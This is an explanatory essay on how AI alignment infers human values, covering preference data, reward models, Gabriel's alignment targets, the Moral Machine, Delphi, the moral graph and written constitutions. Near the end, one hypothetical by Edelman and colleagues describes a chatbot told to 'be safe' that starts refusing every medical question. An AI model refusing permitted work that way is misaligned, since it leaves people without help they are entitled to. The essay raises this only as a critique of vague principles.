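A real reward model uses many features that nobody has named, so it is hard to tell which of them always occur together in the data. Asking raters for their reasons would help, although people don't always know why they chose something.

### What else lies behind a choice

Economists have long criticized the idea that values determine preferences. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) illustrates with his example of torture. If hearing of someone being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture will also make you feel better. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. A person who acts from commitment may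 knowingly choose what is worse for her, so an observer can't infer what benefits her from what she chose.

*Rational Fools* argues that a single ranking of options is too simple to describe a person, and proposes adding metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. For example, a smoker's everyday ranking puts a cigarette above no cigarette, but he may also wish he had the ranking of someone who doesn't want to smoke. A dataset of his purchases would reflect his everyday ranking but not this wish.

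Economists often describe people as maximising their utility, a number for how much they prefer each outcome. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* explains that Sen thinks commitment casts doubt on this way of describing economic behaviour. Whether he is right makes little difference for training, because even if one formula can describe choices made from self-interest, sympathy and commitment, the choice alone doesn't show which motive produced it.

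Many choices don't come from a person's values. Edelman and colleagues say that a record of preferences mixes values with things such as impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to her family's expectations, and her choices would look the same either way.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several targets for AI alignment that people tend to confuse. The differences are clear in the case of a man who gambles too much and asks an assistant to find the betting site with the best odds.

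| Target | The assistant does | For the gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Finds the site with the best odds, even an unlicensed one |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by the request | Finds a legal site that takes bets on tonight's match |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Sends him betting offers every evening, because he always clicks on them |
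| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and well informed | Shows him his losses for the year first |
| Interests | What is good for him | Helps him to stop |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society defines that | Refuses to help him bet his children's rent money |

Gabriel gives three objections to revealed preferences as a target. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and they adapt their preferences to what they can get. A woman who has never had the chance to study may say that she doesn't want to, and a system that satisfied her preferences would leave her without an education. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that, for similar reasons, revealed preferences are not enough.

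Gabriel also argues that even perfect data wouldn't be enough. Data can show what people choose or believe, but people can be mistaken about what is right, so a system can't become ethical just by learning from their existing choices. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than to find the one true morality and program it in.

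### Whether values fit on one scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain what is lost when a value is reduced to a score. A preference is a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. The word can mean that a person likes the option more, tends to choose it or judges it better overall. Beauty, humour and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. To judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. A list of helpful and unhelpful actions doesn't contain that procedure, so a model trained on the list may misjudge what would help a person with an unusual goal.

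They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to weigh them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good.

Scores can't represent being torn between values such as freedom and security. Suppose a woman is so torn between staying and moving that she is equally likely to choose either when surveyed. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two options equal scores. Now add a third option, staying with a slightly higher income, which she prefers to staying without it 95% of the time. This implies a score gap of ln 19, or about 2.94. Since "stay" and "move" have the same score, the formula also predicts that she will choose staying with the higher income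 over moving 95% of the time. But a small rise in income won't settle a choice between freedom and security, and she will probably still be torn, so no set of three scores would fit all her answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. For wider uses, they suggest formats that keep several values separate. They also suggest a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides.

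Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose changing the target. They point out that raters in projects like InstructGPT mostly answer questions such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. A rater who hates poetry can therefore still pick the better poem. They call these goodness-of-a-kind judgements. In their view, such training already teaches a system the standards of a social role, that of an assistant, and developers are wrong to describe it as learning human preferences.

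They think developers should choose these standards openly and give everyone affected a say. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user values and help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to calm a user who wants revenge and refuse to help harm anyone.

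This is a more accurate account of what raters do, but it doesn't solve the problem with the prank. Both raters applied the standard of a good assistant when they rejected the letter, but they had different ideas of that standard. A role can also have bad standards. A debt collector's assistant, for instance, might be considered good at the job because it frightens people.

### The case for preferences

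One reply from defenders of preference training is that a reward can represent almost anything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the same mathematics can accommodate any of Gabriel's targets, and that rewards can encode any desired behaviour if they can depend on what happened earlier. That condition matters for a value such as keeping promises, because whether an action breaks a promise depends on what someone said before. So a suitable reward exists, but a developer still has to infer it from people's choices, and in the prank example many rewards fit those choices equally well.

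Another reply is to use better preferences, such as what the gambler would choose if he had slept well, knew his losses and had thought the matter over. This answers many objections to revealed preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. It works best when a person changes his mind because he learns something. It helps less when his values change, for instance when he takes up religion, because neither the old nor the new preferences are simply better informed.

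Edelman and colleagues object that idealised preferences depend on the values they were supposed to replace. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions, such as addiction, make a choice unreliable, and a list of preferences can't settle those questions. This is a fair criticism of any claim to neutrality, but it is less damaging to a developer who makes such assumptions openly. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a choice made while drunk is poor evidence of a person's values.

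A third reply is that people are entitled to make their own choices, including bad ones. A company that overrides what users ask for in the name of their deeper values needs to know those values better than the users do, and it has an incentive to conclude that they value its products. Preferences come from the users themselves. This argument is a strong reason to let adults decide about their own lives. It is weaker when a choice affects others, and it doesn't apply directly to paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions.

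The most practical reply is that values have no comparable measure. Comparisons are cheap to collect, and a developer can check a reward model against choices it has not seen. Gabriel describes values as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, but Klingefjord and colleagues object that this definition is too vague to use. These are good reasons to treat preferences as evidence about values, but they don't show that a fitted score preserves what matters. All three weightings in the prank example would pass a test made up of further pranks that are both cruel and illegal.

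### Asking for moral verdicts

Researchers can also ask people directly about right and wrong instead of inferring their values from their preferences. The largest such effort is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die, for example two elderly pedestrians or a child in the car. The characters differed in age, sex, fitness, social status and number, some were animals, and some were crossing against the lights. By 2018 Awad and colleagues had collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most clearly, people tended to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

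The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless used about 18 million of the comparisons to model each of 1.3 million visitors. They then combined the models' predictions in a simulated vote to decide dilemmas that nobody had seen. The system demonstrated a method and did not control any cars.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out in 2020 that the Moral Machine website never let people say that the car should treat everyone alike. When they offered that option, most people chose it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age. A visitor who saves the child when forced to choose may still think it wrong to build cars that compare people's ages, but the website recorded only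 the choice.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, used everyday situations instead of dilemmas. Liwei Jiang and colleagues assembled 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from American crowd workers, and trained a language model to predict them. Given a short description of a situation, the model returned a phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Its answers matched people's judgements on more than 90% of held-out examples, and they differed between killing a bear to save a child and killing a bear to please a child.

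When the public tried Delphi, however, it also approved of committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Words about happiness usually accompany acceptable actions, and a model that has learned this association can match crowd workers on ordinary cases without having learned why killing is wrong. Critics led by Zeerak Talat also objected to the project's aim, arguing that presenting crowd workers' averaged opinions as a verdict turns a description of what some people think into an instruction about what to do. Delphi's developers replied that it was an experiment in describing people's moral judgements and that nobody should take advice from it.

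Klingefjord and colleagues criticise such datasets for a different reason. ETHICS, another collection of moral judgements, labels the scenario "I pushed the elderly man in the wheelchair to the ground" as "unacceptable". Almost everybody would agree, so the label is reliable, but people seldom ask a chatbot about cases like that.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect the criteria behind people's judgements. They recruited a sample of 500 Americans that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

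The process, which typically took 15 minutes, had three stages:

1. **An interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what the assistant should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired, and what that person would pay attention to.
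2. **A value card.** The chatbot turned the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. Participants could edit it until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.
3. **Votes on which value is wiser.** GPT-4 wrote stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser.

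The cards are more specific than single words. "Honesty", for example, can become a card about matching claims to the evidence, or another about noticing how a listener might misunderstand. Where most voters agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context, the researchers drew an arrow between them. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the wisest value for a context, they used PageRank, the formula with which Google first ranked web pages. Suppose voters consider value A wiser than each of four others, and value D wiser than A. A has won four comparisons and D only one. In its standard form, PageRank gives each value a base score of 0.15 and adds 85% of the score of each value that voters placed directly below it. In this example, the four lowest values score 0.15 each, and

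A = 0.15 + 0.85 × (4 × 0.15) = 0.66

D = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.66 = 0.71

Value D ranks first because it improves on a value that itself improves on many others. The researchers hope that this moves expertise up the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. To test this, they found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value in those conversations. As the researchers counted more votes, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. The test covers only one value in one scenario, and that value appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13.

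Of the 500 participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought that their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph, even if others had voted that a different value was wiser. People who began with ideological statements were as satisfied with their cards as anyone else. But people can be expected to approve of a card they have edited until they like it, and their approval doesn't show that the card describes how they choose.

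The votes are also open to doubt. The researchers wrote GPT-4's instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how much such stories sway people. In another test, participants picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any situation, especially since the software selected cards that resembled the participant's own.

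Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, which would have tested the idea properly. They only describe how a developer could do so, by finding the winning value for a conversation and having people or a language model rate how well each reply follows it. They also did not try the process outside the United States. They add that some conflicts are struggles for power and may have no wiser value that both sides can accept, and that the best values for a chatbot may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

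### Written principles and the public

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has used written principles to train its models since 2022. In its method, constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a list of principles, called a constitution. These judgements replace human comparisons in training. Company staff wrote the early constitutions.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. Participants used Polis, a website on which people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, which revealed two groups of opinion. The organisers kept statements with broad support across both groups, removed duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles. They left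 out statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether to put the common good before individual liberty. About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories the researchers tested, such as age and disability. Unlike the moral graph work, this experiment trained a model and found a difference in behaviour. But the public supplied only the wording of the principles, and a language model decided what each principle meant for each answer.

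Klingefjord and colleagues object to the wording of the principles. The top Polis statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who vote for the second may mean opposite things by it, and a list of principles doesn't show which one applies when two conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues repeated the Polis exercise with similar samples, and participants in the moral graph rated the process higher on every question about its legitimacy. An independent comparison would carry more weight, because they were testing their own method.

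In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and the moral graph came from that programme. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests and explain their rankings, then compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI itself decided what to do, changing some passages and declining to make other changes.

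In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for most of its instructions and relies more on judgement than on rules. Staff wrote it with comments from outside experts and Claude models, and the public did not vote on its contents. A model can handle the prank better with a document that gives reasons. If the document says that deceiving people is wrong because it hurts them, the model has some basis for rejecting the lie about the speech as well as the forged letter.

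Edelman and colleagues, writing in December 2025, doubt that text alone can reliably capture human values. They imagine a student asking a chatbot that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. All three could count as helpful. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the system may start refusing every medical question, and nobody can predict such effects from the text. Their examples are mostly short principles, and a long document that gives reasons leaves fewer gaps, but as they point out, developers still have no way to verify how a model will interpret it.

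They want developers to use what they call thick models of value, which set rules for what can count as a value without deciding which values are best. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. One such rule might exclude criteria that are only means to something else, such as getting rich. Another might allow a new value only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. The moral graph is their main example of such a model.

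*Full-Stack Alignment* concedes that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Support for the approach is also less broad than the number of papers suggests, because the papers share authors. The many co-authors of *Full-Stack Alignment* include Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, as well as Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe, who wrote the moral graph paper.

A grammar of values may also not be neutral. The moral graph paper classes "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and lists, among the values behind it, whether the chatbot can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many believers would say that they obey because God commands it, not because of anyone's experience. If the interview gave such a believer a card with that value, she could at least rewrite it, which a rater who only chooses between two answers cannot do.
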